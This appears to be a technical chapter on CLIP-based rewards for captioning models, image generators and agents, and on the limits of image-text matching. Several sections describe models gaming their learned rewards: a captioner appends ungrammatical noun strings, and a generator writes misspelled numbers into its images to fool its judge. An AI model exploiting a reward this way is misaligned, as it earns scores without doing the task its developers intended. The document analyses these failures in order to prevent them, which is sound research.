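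Cho and colleagues built FineCapEval, a set of 1,000 images, to test captions for detail. Five people described the background, objects and relations in each image and also wrote a detailed caption. In the table, "photo found" is how often CLIP ranked the right photograph first when given the caption. The next three columns give the percentage of the annotators' words that the captions contained, and the last uses CIDEr to compare the captions with the annotators' detailed ones.

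| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr on COCO | Photo found | Background | Objects | Relations | Detailed caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% | 11.6 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 13.5 |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% | 13.1 | 23.1 | 22.4 | 12.8 |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% | 20.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 13.9 |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4% | 13.0 | 23.4 | 21.7 | 13.0 |
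| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% | 21.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 19.3 |

CLIP matched captions to their photographs more often when the captions came from a model trained with CLIPScore (42.5%) than when they were human reference captions (29.5%). This comparison is partly circular, because CLIP also supplied the reward. The result for background descriptions is better evidence, since people wrote those descriptions without CLIP. But that measure counts only the words a caption includes, which favors longer captions.

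### Broken grammar

Training with CLIPScore alone often produced ungrammatical captions. One about aeroplanes at an airport ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The captions' CIDEr score on COCO fell to 11.2, partly because of such endings and partly because they mentioned details missing from the references. CLIP's training does little to teach it to penalise bad grammar, because the wrong captions in a training batch belong to other pictures and the encoder can reject them by their content alone.

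Cho and colleagues therefore taught the text encoder about grammar. A program damaged reference captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. A small network on top of the text embedding learned to give intact captions a grammar score $g$ near 1 and damaged ones a score near 0. The researchers trained it together with the text encoder, kept CLIP's original loss and left the image encoder unchanged. The new reward was

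$$R(I,c) = 2\cdot\text{CLIP-S}(I,c) + g(c)$$

Suppose a string of stray nouns raises CLIPScore by 0.03 and lowers $g$ from 0.9 to 0.1. The captioner gains 0.06 from the first change and loses 0.8 from the second, so adding the nouns lowers its total reward. With this reward, CIDEr on COCO recovered to 71.0, and the match with the detailed captions rose to 19.3, the best in the table. Computing the reward requires no reference captions, but the method still needs them for the imitation stage and for training the grammar score.

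Training on the unweighted sum of CIDEr and CLIPScore also kept the captions grammatical, but they were hardly more detailed than with CIDEr alone. CIDEr probably varies much more from caption to caption than CLIPScore does, so it would dominate the sum.

Human raters compared captions for 50 images. They preferred the grammar version in 51.0% of judgments and the CIDEr version in 30.8%. When the grammar version was compared with the captioner that had only imitated references, raters preferred the grammar version by 49.0% to 41.8%. This gap could be due to chance even if all 500 judgments were independent.

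This method suits one-sentence captions. CLIP's text encoder has a 77-token limit, so it can't score the whole of a long paragraph like those current vision-language models can write. A reward for longer captions can measure how much a reader would learn from them. Cho and colleagues cite a 2020 approach by Lee and colleagues that used a question-answering model's accuracy as the reward, which favours captions with enough information to answer questions about the picture. Some image generators are now trained with question-answering rewards too.

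### Diffusion as a series of decisions

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each of these steps as an action. The state is the prompt $c$, the step number and the current noisy picture $x_t$. The action is the next, slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$. The reward $r$ is zero until the picture is finished. Their method, DDPO, estimates the gradient as

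$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

The probability inside the sum is easy to compute because each step draws from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction. The update makes a step more probable by moving the prediction towards the picture drawn at that step. It does this for all 50 steps when the finished picture scores above average, and moves the predictions away from the drawn pictures when it scores below average.

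DDPO needs only the score, so the reward can be any program that computes one. ReFL, an alternative, uses the gradient of the score, which requires a differentiable reward and a lot of memory for video.

Black and colleagues used several rewards, including an aesthetic score from a linear model that was trained on 176,000 human ratings and takes CLIP's image embeddings as input. To reward a match with the prompt, they had the generative model LLaVA describe the picture and compared the description with the prompt using a text-similarity measure, instead of using the CLIP cosine between prompt and picture. Pictures became much more faithful to prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The original model had never succeeded at that prompt, so it could learn it only because training on easier prompts carried over.

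### Adding randomness to flow models

Many newer generators, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, are flow models. They learn a velocity $v$ that moves an image from noise at $t=1$ to its finished form at $t=0$. The starting noise determines the whole path, so there are no alternative steps for reinforcement learning to try.

Two papers from May 2025 solved this in much the same way: Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*. (Jie Liu, who led *Flow-GRPO*, is not the Liu of *Modest-Align*.) In Flow-GRPO, each step becomes

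$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Big[v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)\,v\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise, $\sigma_t$ sets its strength and $\Delta t$ is negative, because time runs down to zero. The expression $x_t+(1-t)v$ is the network's estimate of the original noise. Each step therefore removes slightly more of the old noise and puts new noise in its place. With small enough steps, the finished pictures have the same distribution as before, but the path now involves chance.

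Both methods then use GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at one task. For each prompt, the model makes a group of pictures, 12 in DanceGRPO and 24 in Flow-GRPO, and picture $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four pictures have cosines of 0.30, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.34, their advantages are about −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. Normalization removes the constant part of the cosine and any multiplier, so the plain cosine and CLIPScore give the same advantages. The drawback, as with running normalization, is that when scores are nearly equal, the encoder's noise produces full-sized advantages.

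Every step in generating a picture receives the same advantage, although some steps matter more. Xue and colleagues found that the first 30% of steps, starting from noise, contributed most to learning, but training on those alone did worse than training on all of them. They settled on training on a random 60% of steps. Liu and colleagues made training pictures in 10 steps instead of 40, which made training more than four times as fast. These pictures were visibly worse, but their ranking within a group was still informative.

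*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in GRPO methods since mid-2025, including for video, speech and 3D shapes. *OP-GRPO* (2026) trains flow models on images generated by their earlier versions and uses probability ratios to correct for the difference between versions.

### PickScore and HPS

Two of the most common rewards for image generators, PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score), are CLIP models that their developers fine-tuned on people's choices. For PickScore, people saw two pictures made from the same prompt and picked the better one. Training then raises the probability of the chosen picture:

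$$P(\text{1 chosen}) = \frac{\exp(s_1)}{\exp(s_1)+\exp(s_2)}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scaled cosines between the prompt and each picture. The formula has the same form as CLIP's contrastive loss, but instead of unrelated pictures, PickScore has to separate two attempts at the same prompt, which is also the comparison that GRPO makes.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training on PickScore raised the average score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 21.72 to 23.31. If two images for the same prompt differed by that much, PickScore's formula would predict that people choose the higher-scoring one 83% of the time.

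Human choices also depend on beauty, so these scores measure more than the match with the prompt. They can also miss flaws. *AsyncDiff* (2025), a paper on choosing the timesteps at which a generator removes noise, finds that some existing metrics favour added local detail but are fairly insensitive to faint background noise. *Rex* (2025) notes that ImageReward, another preference model, starts from a network called BLIP instead of CLIP. This makes it a somewhat more independent check on a CLIP-based reward.

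### Scores before and after training

Xue and colleagues trained each of two generators with HPS alone and with HPS and CLIP score together. Their CLIP scores appear to be cosines that were not multiplied by 2.5. They did not use the metrics in the last two columns of the table as training rewards. GenEval uses prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes" and an object detector that checks the number, colour and position of the objects.

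| Generator and reward | HPS | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, untrained | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| with CLIP score | – | 0.421 | – | – |
| with HPS | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| with HPS and CLIP score | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |
| FLUX, untrained | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| with HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| with HPS and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

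Xue and colleagues report that training with CLIP score as the only reward raised the score from 0.363 to 0.421, compared with 0.381 for DDPO and 0.418 for ReFL. These figures measure how well each algorithm raises the score, but they aren't evidence that the pictures improved, because the paper gives no other measure for these models.

The results for mixed rewards are more informative. On FLUX, training with HPS alone lowered GenEval from 0.659 to 0.561, so the images scored well on the preference model but followed the prompts less closely. Adding CLIP score to the reward raised GenEval to 0.687, slightly above the original 0.659. On Stable Diffusion, HPS alone had already raised GenEval by ten points, and CLIP score added nothing. The results don't include the variation between training runs, so the evidence for a benefit on FLUX is a single comparison.

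Xue and colleagues computed a separate advantage for each reward and added the advantages. This gives both rewards the same spread within a group, which avoids the imbalance that probably spoiled the mixture of CIDEr and CLIPScore in captioning.

Combining CLIP score with other rewards can also leave it almost unchanged. *AR-GRPO* (2025) trains a model that generates a picture piece by piece, as a captioner writes word by word, and combines CLIP score with HPS, a separate image-quality score, and the judgments of a generative model. To limit reward hacking, the program rounds CLIP score and HPS to 0.5, 1 or 1.5. HPS rose during training while CLIP score stayed roughly level. The rounding may have contributed, because CLIP score provides no training signal when every picture in a group gets the same rounded value.

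### What over-optimized pictures look like

Xue and colleagues report that pictures from a generator trained only on HPS tend to have an unnatural, "oily" look, with brighter tones and more detail. Adding CLIP score helped a plain photograph of a cup keep looking like a photograph. Training with Black and colleagues' aesthetic reward turned realistic pictures of animals into artistic drawings. Even their reward for matching the prompt made nearly all the pictures more cartoon-like, perhaps because cartoons of animals playing chess are more common than photographs of them, or because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily.

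A generator can earn a high reward without doing the task. When Black and colleagues trained their generator on prompts that asked for a specific number of animals, it learned to write the number into the picture. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA identified them as six. Written words can mislead CLIP in a similar way.

Loss of variety is harder to detect because each picture may look fine. After Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore without any safeguard, the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. Xue and colleagues show the same effect in their own generator. The reward doesn't penalize this repetition because the program scores each picture separately. Once a model has found a high-scoring composition for a prompt, it gains nothing by producing a different one.

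### Penalties for drifting from the original model

A common safeguard subtracts a penalty for moving away from the pretrained generator. *DPOK* (2023), which appeared in the same month as DDPO, adds such a penalty because a model trained purely on a learned reward may overfit to it and lose some of its original skill. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a flow model with random steps it has a simple form:

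$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{|\Delta t|}{2}\Big(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\Big)^2\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

This is the squared difference between the velocities that the trained and original networks predict for the same noisy picture, multiplied by a weight that depends on the step.

Liu and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty in two experiments, one with a rule-based reward for GenEval and one with PickScore. The other columns are learned scores for general prompts: an aesthetic score, ImageReward, and DeQA, which detects distortions and damaged textures.

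| Reward and penalty | Score on the trained task | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | GenEval 0.63, PickScore 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the GenEval reward, the penalty did not reduce task performance and prevented most of the damage to image quality. With PickScore, the quality measures look equally good with or without the penalty, but variety collapsed only without the penalty. None of the scores in the table measures variety.

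This may explain why the two papers disagree. Xue and colleagues left the penalty out because they saw little difference in performance without it. If they judged performance by scores for single pictures, they would have missed the loss of variety. They do have another safeguard, as they start all the pictures in a group from the same noise. With different starting noise, their video generator became unstable and learned to exploit the reward.

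Researchers have also questioned whether the penalty does more than early stopping. Black and colleagues used no penalty and picked the last saved model before the pictures deteriorated, citing earlier work by Gao and colleagues that suggested the two methods might be equivalent. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that they are not. Their model with the penalty took longer to train but reached the same GenEval score as the model without it, while stopping the unpenalised run early would have given a lower score. They still saw occasional reward hacking on some prompts with the penalty.

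### Counting and layout

Evidence is mixed on whether a CLIP reward can improve counting and spatial relations, which CLIP itself often gets wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) used CLIP as the reward for a generator that fills in the hidden parts of a picture, and found clear improvements in counting and in giving each object the right colour. The paper attributes this to GRPO needing only a ranking within each group. Even if CLIP can't tell whether a picture shows exactly four cups, the reward still helps if pictures with four cups tend to score a little higher than pictures with three. In a check on ten counting prompts, CLIP did score the correct count higher.

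Ten prompts is a small sample, and the argument holds only if the ranking errors are small or random. If CLIP consistently scores crowded pictures higher, ranking within a group reproduces that bias.

A rule-based reward can do far more when a program is able to check the result. For counting, Liu and colleagues used

$$r = 1-\frac{|N_{\text{generated}}-N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}$$

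with an object detector supplying the count. Three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. For position and colour, the program gave part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right arrangement or colour. GenEval's counting score rose from 0.50 to 0.95 and its position score from 0.24 to 0.99. Xue and colleagues' mixture of HPS and CLIP score had moved FLUX's overall GenEval score by only about three points, though from a different starting model.

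The 0.95 overstates the model's general skill because the test, though it used new prompts, scored images with the same detector and rules as the reward. Gains were smaller on a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, from 0.59 to 0.68 for numbers and from 0.29 to 0.54 for 2D positions. The model also improved on counts outside its training. After training on two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

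### Asking questions about the picture

Object detectors cannot check most prompts, such as "a tired man waiting in the rain". *FocusDiff* (2025) breaks the prompt into questions and gives them to InternVL2.5, a generative vision-language model with 26 billion parameters. The model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average. For "two red cups to the left of a plate", the questions might cover the number of cups, their colour and their position. A picture with two blue cups in the right place would score about 0.67 because it would fail only the question about colour.

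A single cosine can be high despite that error, since "cups" and "plate" may account for most of the match. The questions check the parts of the prompt separately, so an especially clear plate can't make up for the wrong colour. This takes several queries to a large model for every picture, and a group may contain 24 pictures.

The judge can also be fooled, as LLaVA was by the misspelled turtles. A cautious set-up would combine the questions with a penalty for drift. It would also compare several images generated from each prompt during training, because checking images one at a time cannot detect a loss of variety.

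## Goals that image-text matching scores badly

The cosine similarity between an image and a prompt can stay high when the image shows the right things in the wrong arrangement, which matters for agents as much as for image generators. If the goal prompt is "a red block on a blue block", a frame with the blue block on top still contains every object and colour in the prompt. Other goals fail because the prompt contains a "no" or a number, because the deciding detail covers only a few pixels, or because the task depends on the order of events. These failures need different remedies, and using a larger encoder rarely fixes them.

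### The same words in a different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether encoders can match photographs to captions that differ only in word order. Each of its 400 examples has two photographs and two captions, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". An encoder passes the text test if each photograph scores higher with its own caption than with the other one. It passes the image test if each caption scores higher with its own photograph than with the other one. The group test requires passing both.

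| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Random scores | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

The image test is the closest to a similarity reward, because both compare different pictures with the same sentence. CLIP scored below chance on it. This can happen when one photograph scores higher with both captions, perhaps because it shows the objects more clearly. CLIP then picks the wrong photograph for one of the captions.

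When an example's two photographs came from the same series, with the same people and background, CLIP's image score was 0%, while humans scored 91%. Frames from one simulated room usually look even more alike than those photographs.

Winoground is small, and some of its examples are hard for reasons other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, therefore built a larger and simpler test called ARO, with more than 50,000 cases. In one part, the model scores a photograph against two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP scored the correct caption higher 63% of the time for relations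 like this one and 62% when the captions swapped two objects' attributes, where chance is 50%. For spatial relations such as "behind", its average was only 56%.

### Why the contrastive loss lets CLIP ignore order

During training, CLIP has to match a picture of a horse eating grass to its caption among thousands of others, about subjects such as trains, kitchens and birthday cakes. An encoder that only detects "horse", "grass" and "eating" can already pick the right one. It would need word order only if the batch also contained a caption about grass eating a horse. If the encoder gave both captions the same score, the right one could get a probability of at most 50%, and the loss for that picture would be at least log 2, about 0.69. Without such a caption in the batch, the loss can fall almost to zero even if the encoder ignores word order.

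Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in two standard retrieval datasets, and most models still found the right picture almost as often as before. Cutting the pictures into pieces and rearranging them also had little effect on most models. Retrieval scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an encoder can tell which block is on top.

Their remedy, NegCLIP, adds the missing hard negatives, which are wrong captions and images that closely resemble the right ones. A program swaps nouns, adjectives or phrases in each caption to make a false version, and adds photographs similar to those already in the batch. Fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on COCO this way raised accuracy from 63% to 81% for relations and from 62% to 71% for attributes. When the model had to pick the intact caption over four shuffled ones, its accuracy on COCO rose from 46% to 86%.

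An agent would probably gain less, because these tests compare sentences. An encoder can learn to reject "the grass is eating the horse" without using the picture. *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) cites work showing that methods that ignore the picture rival CLIP on most benchmarks with one image and two captions. A reward uses the same goal prompt for every frame, so a general preference for plausible sentences adds the same amount to each frame's score.

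*Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) also found that training methods of this kind improve results on data similar to the training set, but the gains do not reliably carry over to different scenes. A programmer who uses hard negatives should therefore make them from the agent's own scene, with pictures of both arrangements.

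### Information that the cosine leaves unused

The encoder's embeddings may capture the arrangement even when the model scores low on these tests. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, examined the two encoders separately. They used synthetic scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, and trained linear classifiers to predict the colour of a named object from CLIP's frozen embeddings.

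The classifiers were right for 95% to 99% of new images and at least 99% of new captions, even though the colour-object pairs in the test had not appeared in training. Yet CLIP's cosine similarity was higher for the true caption than for one with the colours swapped only 50% to 58% of the time.

Some of the classifiers' success could come from detecting which colours are present, without detecting which object has which colour. To measure this, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to represent attributes but not which object each one belongs to. Classifiers on those embeddings still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings reached 96% on the same kind of images, well above 66%, so those embeddings do contain information about which colour belongs to which object.

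The researchers then multiplied the text embedding by a trained matrix $A$ before comparing it with the image:

$$r(x) = x\cdot(A\,g)$$

Training only the matrix, using captions with swapped attributes as negatives, raised accuracy on the synthetic scenes to between 94% and 97%. Applying the matrix adds almost no computation to an agent's training, because the program computes $A\,g$ once per goal prompt.

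The matrix worked less well on ordinary photographs. On the swapped captions of SugarCrepe, another test with one image and two captions, accuracy rose from 62% to 74% after training on COCO, but only to 68% after training on a different set of web pictures. Anudeep and Poddar gained less than one point on Winoground with a learned scorer of a similar form. The matrix is therefore more promising for a single simulated scene, where a program can produce labelled examples of every arrangement, than for fixing CLIP in general.

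Miranda and colleagues instead changed what the score compares, leaving the encoders frozen. Their program cuts a picture into many overlapping crops and a caption into phrases, such as "black cat" and "white dog". For each phrase, it finds the crop with the highest cosine similarity to it, then averages these similarities together with one for the full caption.

The test used pairs of synthetic scenes that differ only in which object has which colour, size or material, or in how many objects of each kind there are. The table gives group scores, where chance is again 16.7%. The last four columns break down the results obtained with crops.

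| Encoder | Input width / patch width | Plain cosine | With crops | Colour | Size | Material | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 224 / 32 | 1.4 | 24.9 | 76.5 | 4.7 | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 256 / 32 | 4.5 | 47.6 | 94.9 | 7.1 | 68.3 | 20.2 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 256 / 16 | 4.8 | 56.4 | 96.2 | 18.1 | 91.7 | 19.7 |
| Perception Encoder, base | 224 / 16 | 8.5 | 44.7 | 91.3 | 16.9 | 55.5 | 15.3 |
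| Perception Encoder, giant | 448 / 14 | 3.8 | 52.9 | 97.4 | 6.7 | 92.1 | 15.5 |

Model size barely helped with the plain cosine. The giant SigLIP 2 scored 0.3 points more than the base version, and the giant Perception Encoder scored less than its smaller version. With crops, both giant encoders did better on average than the smaller ones, mainly on material.

The scores for size are probably low because a close crop of a small sphere looks much like a close crop of a large one. Crops also help little with "on top of" or "behind", since no single object shows the relation. The method multiplies the computation needed for the reward, because the image encoder has to process every crop of every frame.

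### Subtracting the swapped sentence

An option that needs less compute is to keep the ordinary embeddings and use the swapped sentence as a negative prompt. In an invented example, a photograph of a tree in a cart scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.29 with the swapped one, while a photograph of a cart in a tree scores 0.27 with its own caption and 0.26 with the swapped one. Each photograph scores higher with its own caption, but a reward for "the shopping cart is in the tree" gives 0.29 to the wrong photograph and 0.27 to the right one. Subtracting each photograph's score on the other sentence gives −0.01 and 0.01, which ranks them correctly.

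Anudeep and Poddar found that in 60% of the cases that CLIP ViT-B/32 failed on Winoground's image test, the correct pairing of photographs and captions had the higher total score, but one photograph scored higher than the other with both captions.

Subtracting one sentence's score from the other's makes the reward more accurate, but it is still a poor guide. In their run, CLIP passed the image test on 11.25% of examples, and in the rest at most one of the two captions scored higher with the right photograph. The plain cosine was therefore right for at most 56% of captions. The difference between the two scores ranks the photographs correctly in 64.5% of examples, where chance is 50%. For the largest SigLIP model they tested, the cosine is right for at most 58% of captions and the difference in 70% of examples, which still leaves three in ten ranked wrongly.

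The second sentence has to describe the outcome that the goal could be confused with. Anudeep and Poddar removed the direction of a prompt that only listed the caption's nouns, which is close to subtracting a baseline prompt's score, and the image score fell slightly, to 10.25%. So "a red block and a blue block" is likely to be a poor comparison for "a red block on a blue block", and "a blue block on a red block" a better one.

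### "No cups" and "four cups"

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples that test whether encoders can use words such as "no" and "without". In one task, the model chooses among four descriptions of a picture, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each description says that the picture includes something, that it does not include something, or both. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description was positive and 3% of the time when it was negative.

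An encoder can score this far below chance if it matches the nouns and ignores the "not". A picture of a dog then fits "this image does not include a dog" better than "this image does not include a cat". The researchers also found that CLIP's embeddings of the positive and negative versions of many such sentences overlapped.

Using image-text similarity as a reward can reverse a goal that contains a negation. An agent told to produce "a table with no cups on it" may get a higher reward by leaving the cups where they are, because the image then contains both objects mentioned in the text.

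Alhamoud and colleagues compared three sizes of CLIP, with image encoders of 86 to 632 million parameters, and found no improvement with size. SigLIP and the newer encoder AIMV2 were no better. NegCLIP, which was trained on hard negatives for word order, scored 28.6% on the COCO version of the four-way task, compared with 39.2% for ordinary CLIP.

Training on negation itself did help. The researchers used a language model to add mentions of absent objects to the captions of about 10 million web pictures, after an object detector had checked that the objects were absent. They combined the usual contrastive loss with a loss for choosing the correct caption out of four. CLIP's score rose to 54.4% and NegCLIP's to 56.2%, so both still chose wrongly almost half the time. On video clips, which the researchers encoded by averaging four frames, CLIP's score rose from 32.1% to 44.9%.

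Generative models have trouble with negation too. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models and found significant weaknesses, with performance that first fell and then rose as models got larger. The easiest remedy is to rewrite the goal without negation, for example as "a bare wooden table". Alternatively, the program can score "a table with cups on it" and subtract the result.

Counting has improved even less. In the synthetic scenes of Miranda and colleagues, no encoder scored above 20.2% on number, close to the 16.7% expected from random scores. The crops that raised colour scores above 90% made only a small difference. A crop with one red sphere may match "three red spheres" quite well, and taking only the best crop for each phrase ignores how many others matched. When success depends on the number of objects, an object detector that counts them is the better tool, as it was for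 the image generators that had to draw four giraffes.

### Details smaller than a patch

An encoder can't score a difference that is lost when the image is shrunk to fit its input. Suppose a camera shows 64 cm of table, and a peg 2 cm thick has to go into a hole. The program shrinks the image to 224 pixels across for CLIP, so each centimetre covers 3.5 pixels and the peg is 7 pixels wide, as it was in the *Reward-Zero* benchmark. A sharper camera doesn't help if the program still shrinks its image to 224 pixels.

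Each of ViT-B/32's 32-pixel squares then covers about 9 cm of the table. The end of the peg occupies 7 by 7 pixels, about 5% of one square and 0.1% of the image. The network's first step converts the 3,072 colour values in each square into 768 numbers. These can still include information about the peg, but it is mixed with information about everything else in the square. The peg moves less than 4 pixels in the last centimetre of the insertion.

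The programmer can reduce this problem by changing the encoder or cropping the image. With 16-pixel patches, the end of the peg fills about 19% of a patch. With the giant Perception Encoder's 448-pixel input and 14-pixel patches, the peg is 14 pixels wide and can fill a whole patch. A fixed crop around the hole may help as much without a new encoder. If the crop is 16 cm wide, the peg is 28 pixels wide in CLIP's ordinary input. Scoring both the wide view and the crop keeps the arm's approach in the reward, but requires encoding two images per frame.

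Higher input resolution does not guarantee a better score. The giant Perception Encoder has the largest input of the five encoders in the table, but its plain cosine scored only 3.8. The humanoid also never learned to cross its arms, even though crossed arms cover far more than a few pixels. Resolution determines whether a detail reaches the encoder, but the text score must also depend on that detail. A linear classifier trained on the frozen embeddings of labelled frames can separate these two problems. If it can't tell a peg in the hole from one beside it, changing the prompt is unlikely to help.

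### Goals that depend on how or in what order

A photograph of a closed drawer with a cup inside does not show whether the robot put the cup in gently or wiped it first. For goals that depend on how or in what order the robot acts, even a perfect score for each frame is not enough. If the reward at each step depends only on the current frame, two runs with the same frames in a different order have the same total reward before discounting. Discounting only favours the run whose high-scoring frames come earlier.

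*ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can judge such tasks from video. The dataset has more than 4,000 videos with step-by-step descriptions. Over 3,000 come from a simulated home, more than 900 show people doing tasks in the real world, and 53 come from Minecraft. The videos range from level 1, with a single action such as putting a banana in a closet, to level 8, with eight actions in a row.

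The researchers grouped the videos into small matching problems, each testing one ability. In the problems about order, the videos show the same actions in different sequences. In one, for example, someone puts a fork in a sink, turns on the water and picks the fork up again. In another, the person picks up the fork, puts it back and turns on the water. The model scores each video against every description, and its answer is the description with the highest score.

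They tested three models:

- CLIP encoded 32 frames separately, and the program averaged the embeddings.
- ViCLIP, a video encoder, received 8 frames together.
- GPT-4o, a generative model, received 16 frames, described them, and then rated each description from 0 to 5.

All three recognised objects well. CLIP and ViCLIP were worse at recognising whether a lamp was on or a drawer was open, and poor at recognising whether someone had carried out a specific action correctly, such as whether they had heated a banana in a microwave or had only put it in without switching the microwave on.

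On the problems about order, CLIP and ViCLIP scored barely above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Averaging discards the order of the frames, so CLIP could only use indirect clues, such as a frame in which the water is running while the fork is still in the sink. GPT-4o did better on short sequences, but its performance began to fall after four actions and was about half its starting value at eight.

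A test using only problems whose videos contained different actions would have hidden this. CLIP's performance on those problems hardly fell as the number of actions rose from two to eight, because recognising the objects was often enough to find the right description.

ViCLIP's results are weak evidence against video encoders in general. At level 8, it had on average one frame per action, and Wybitul and colleagues suspect that CLIP did better even when both received 8 frames because ViCLIP is smaller. Video training has helped with short movements in familiar scenes, such as hunting cows in Minecraft, where only the version of MineCLIP that could use frame order worked. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer generative models may well follow longer sequences.

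For now, it is more reliable to have the program track the order of steps than to rely on the encoder for it. The program stores a list of steps with a goal prompt for each, rewards only the current step, and moves to the next when the score or a sensor indicates success. The policy needs the step number as an input, because the same frame now earns different rewards at different steps. This handles "first the cup, then the drawer", but not "gently", which needs a measurement such as the force at the gripper.

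### Limits of any single-vector score

Most of the failures above are limits of current models. The trained matrix shows that vectors of CLIP's size can distinguish a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. Negation scores also rose after training on better data, with vectors of the same size.

An encoder that added up one vector per word could not distinguish "red cube, blue sphere" from "blue cube, red sphere", because the two sums would be identical. Anudeep and Poddar cite a proof by Kang and colleagues that embeddings built by adding up the parts of objects cannot make this distinction. An encoder can avoid the problem by giving "red cube" its own direction, but the number of such combinations grows quickly with the number of objects, colours and relations.

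Another limit remains no matter how the model is trained. If each embedding had only two coordinates and length 1, all embeddings would lie on a circle, and the two pictures with the highest cosine for a given sentence would always be neighbours on it. Six pictures form 15 pairs, but only 6 of these are neighbours, so no sentence could have any of the other 9 pairs as its two best matches.

Vectors with more dimensions can produce more combinations of top results. But for any fixed number of dimensions, there are sets of top results that no single vector can produce, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) summarises the finding of Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, connects this limit to realistic searches. They confirmed it by adjusting the vectors directly on the test answers, without a language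 model, so poor training data cannot explain the limit.

Scores that use several vectors per item, as the crops do, are more flexible than scores that use one. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026) finds that a single vector can need far more numbers than the original set of vectors to imitate a multi-vector score.

An agent with one goal prompt is unlikely to reach this limit, because its reward only has to rank frames along one direction. The limit matters more for a system that must handle any combination of many conditions with one frozen encoder. For such a system, scoring each condition separately and combining the scores in code is safer.

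### A test for the task description

This test needs the goal prompt and two rendered frames, one of the finished task and one of the most likely mistake. It takes a few minutes and no training.

1. Shrink both frames to the encoder's input size and show them to someone who has not seen the run. If they can't tell which one shows success, the reward needs a closer view, several frames or a sensor.
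2. Sort the words of the prompt alphabetically. If the list fits the mistake as well as the success, add the swapped sentence as a negative prompt, or train on pictures of both arrangements.
3. Delete every "no", "not" and "without". If the rest describes the mistake, rewrite the goal in positive words or subtract the score of the unwanted state.
4. Replace each number with "some". If the prompt now fits both frames, use a detector to count.
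5. Measure the part of the image that differs between the frames. If it is narrower than one patch, crop the image or choose an encoder with smaller patches.

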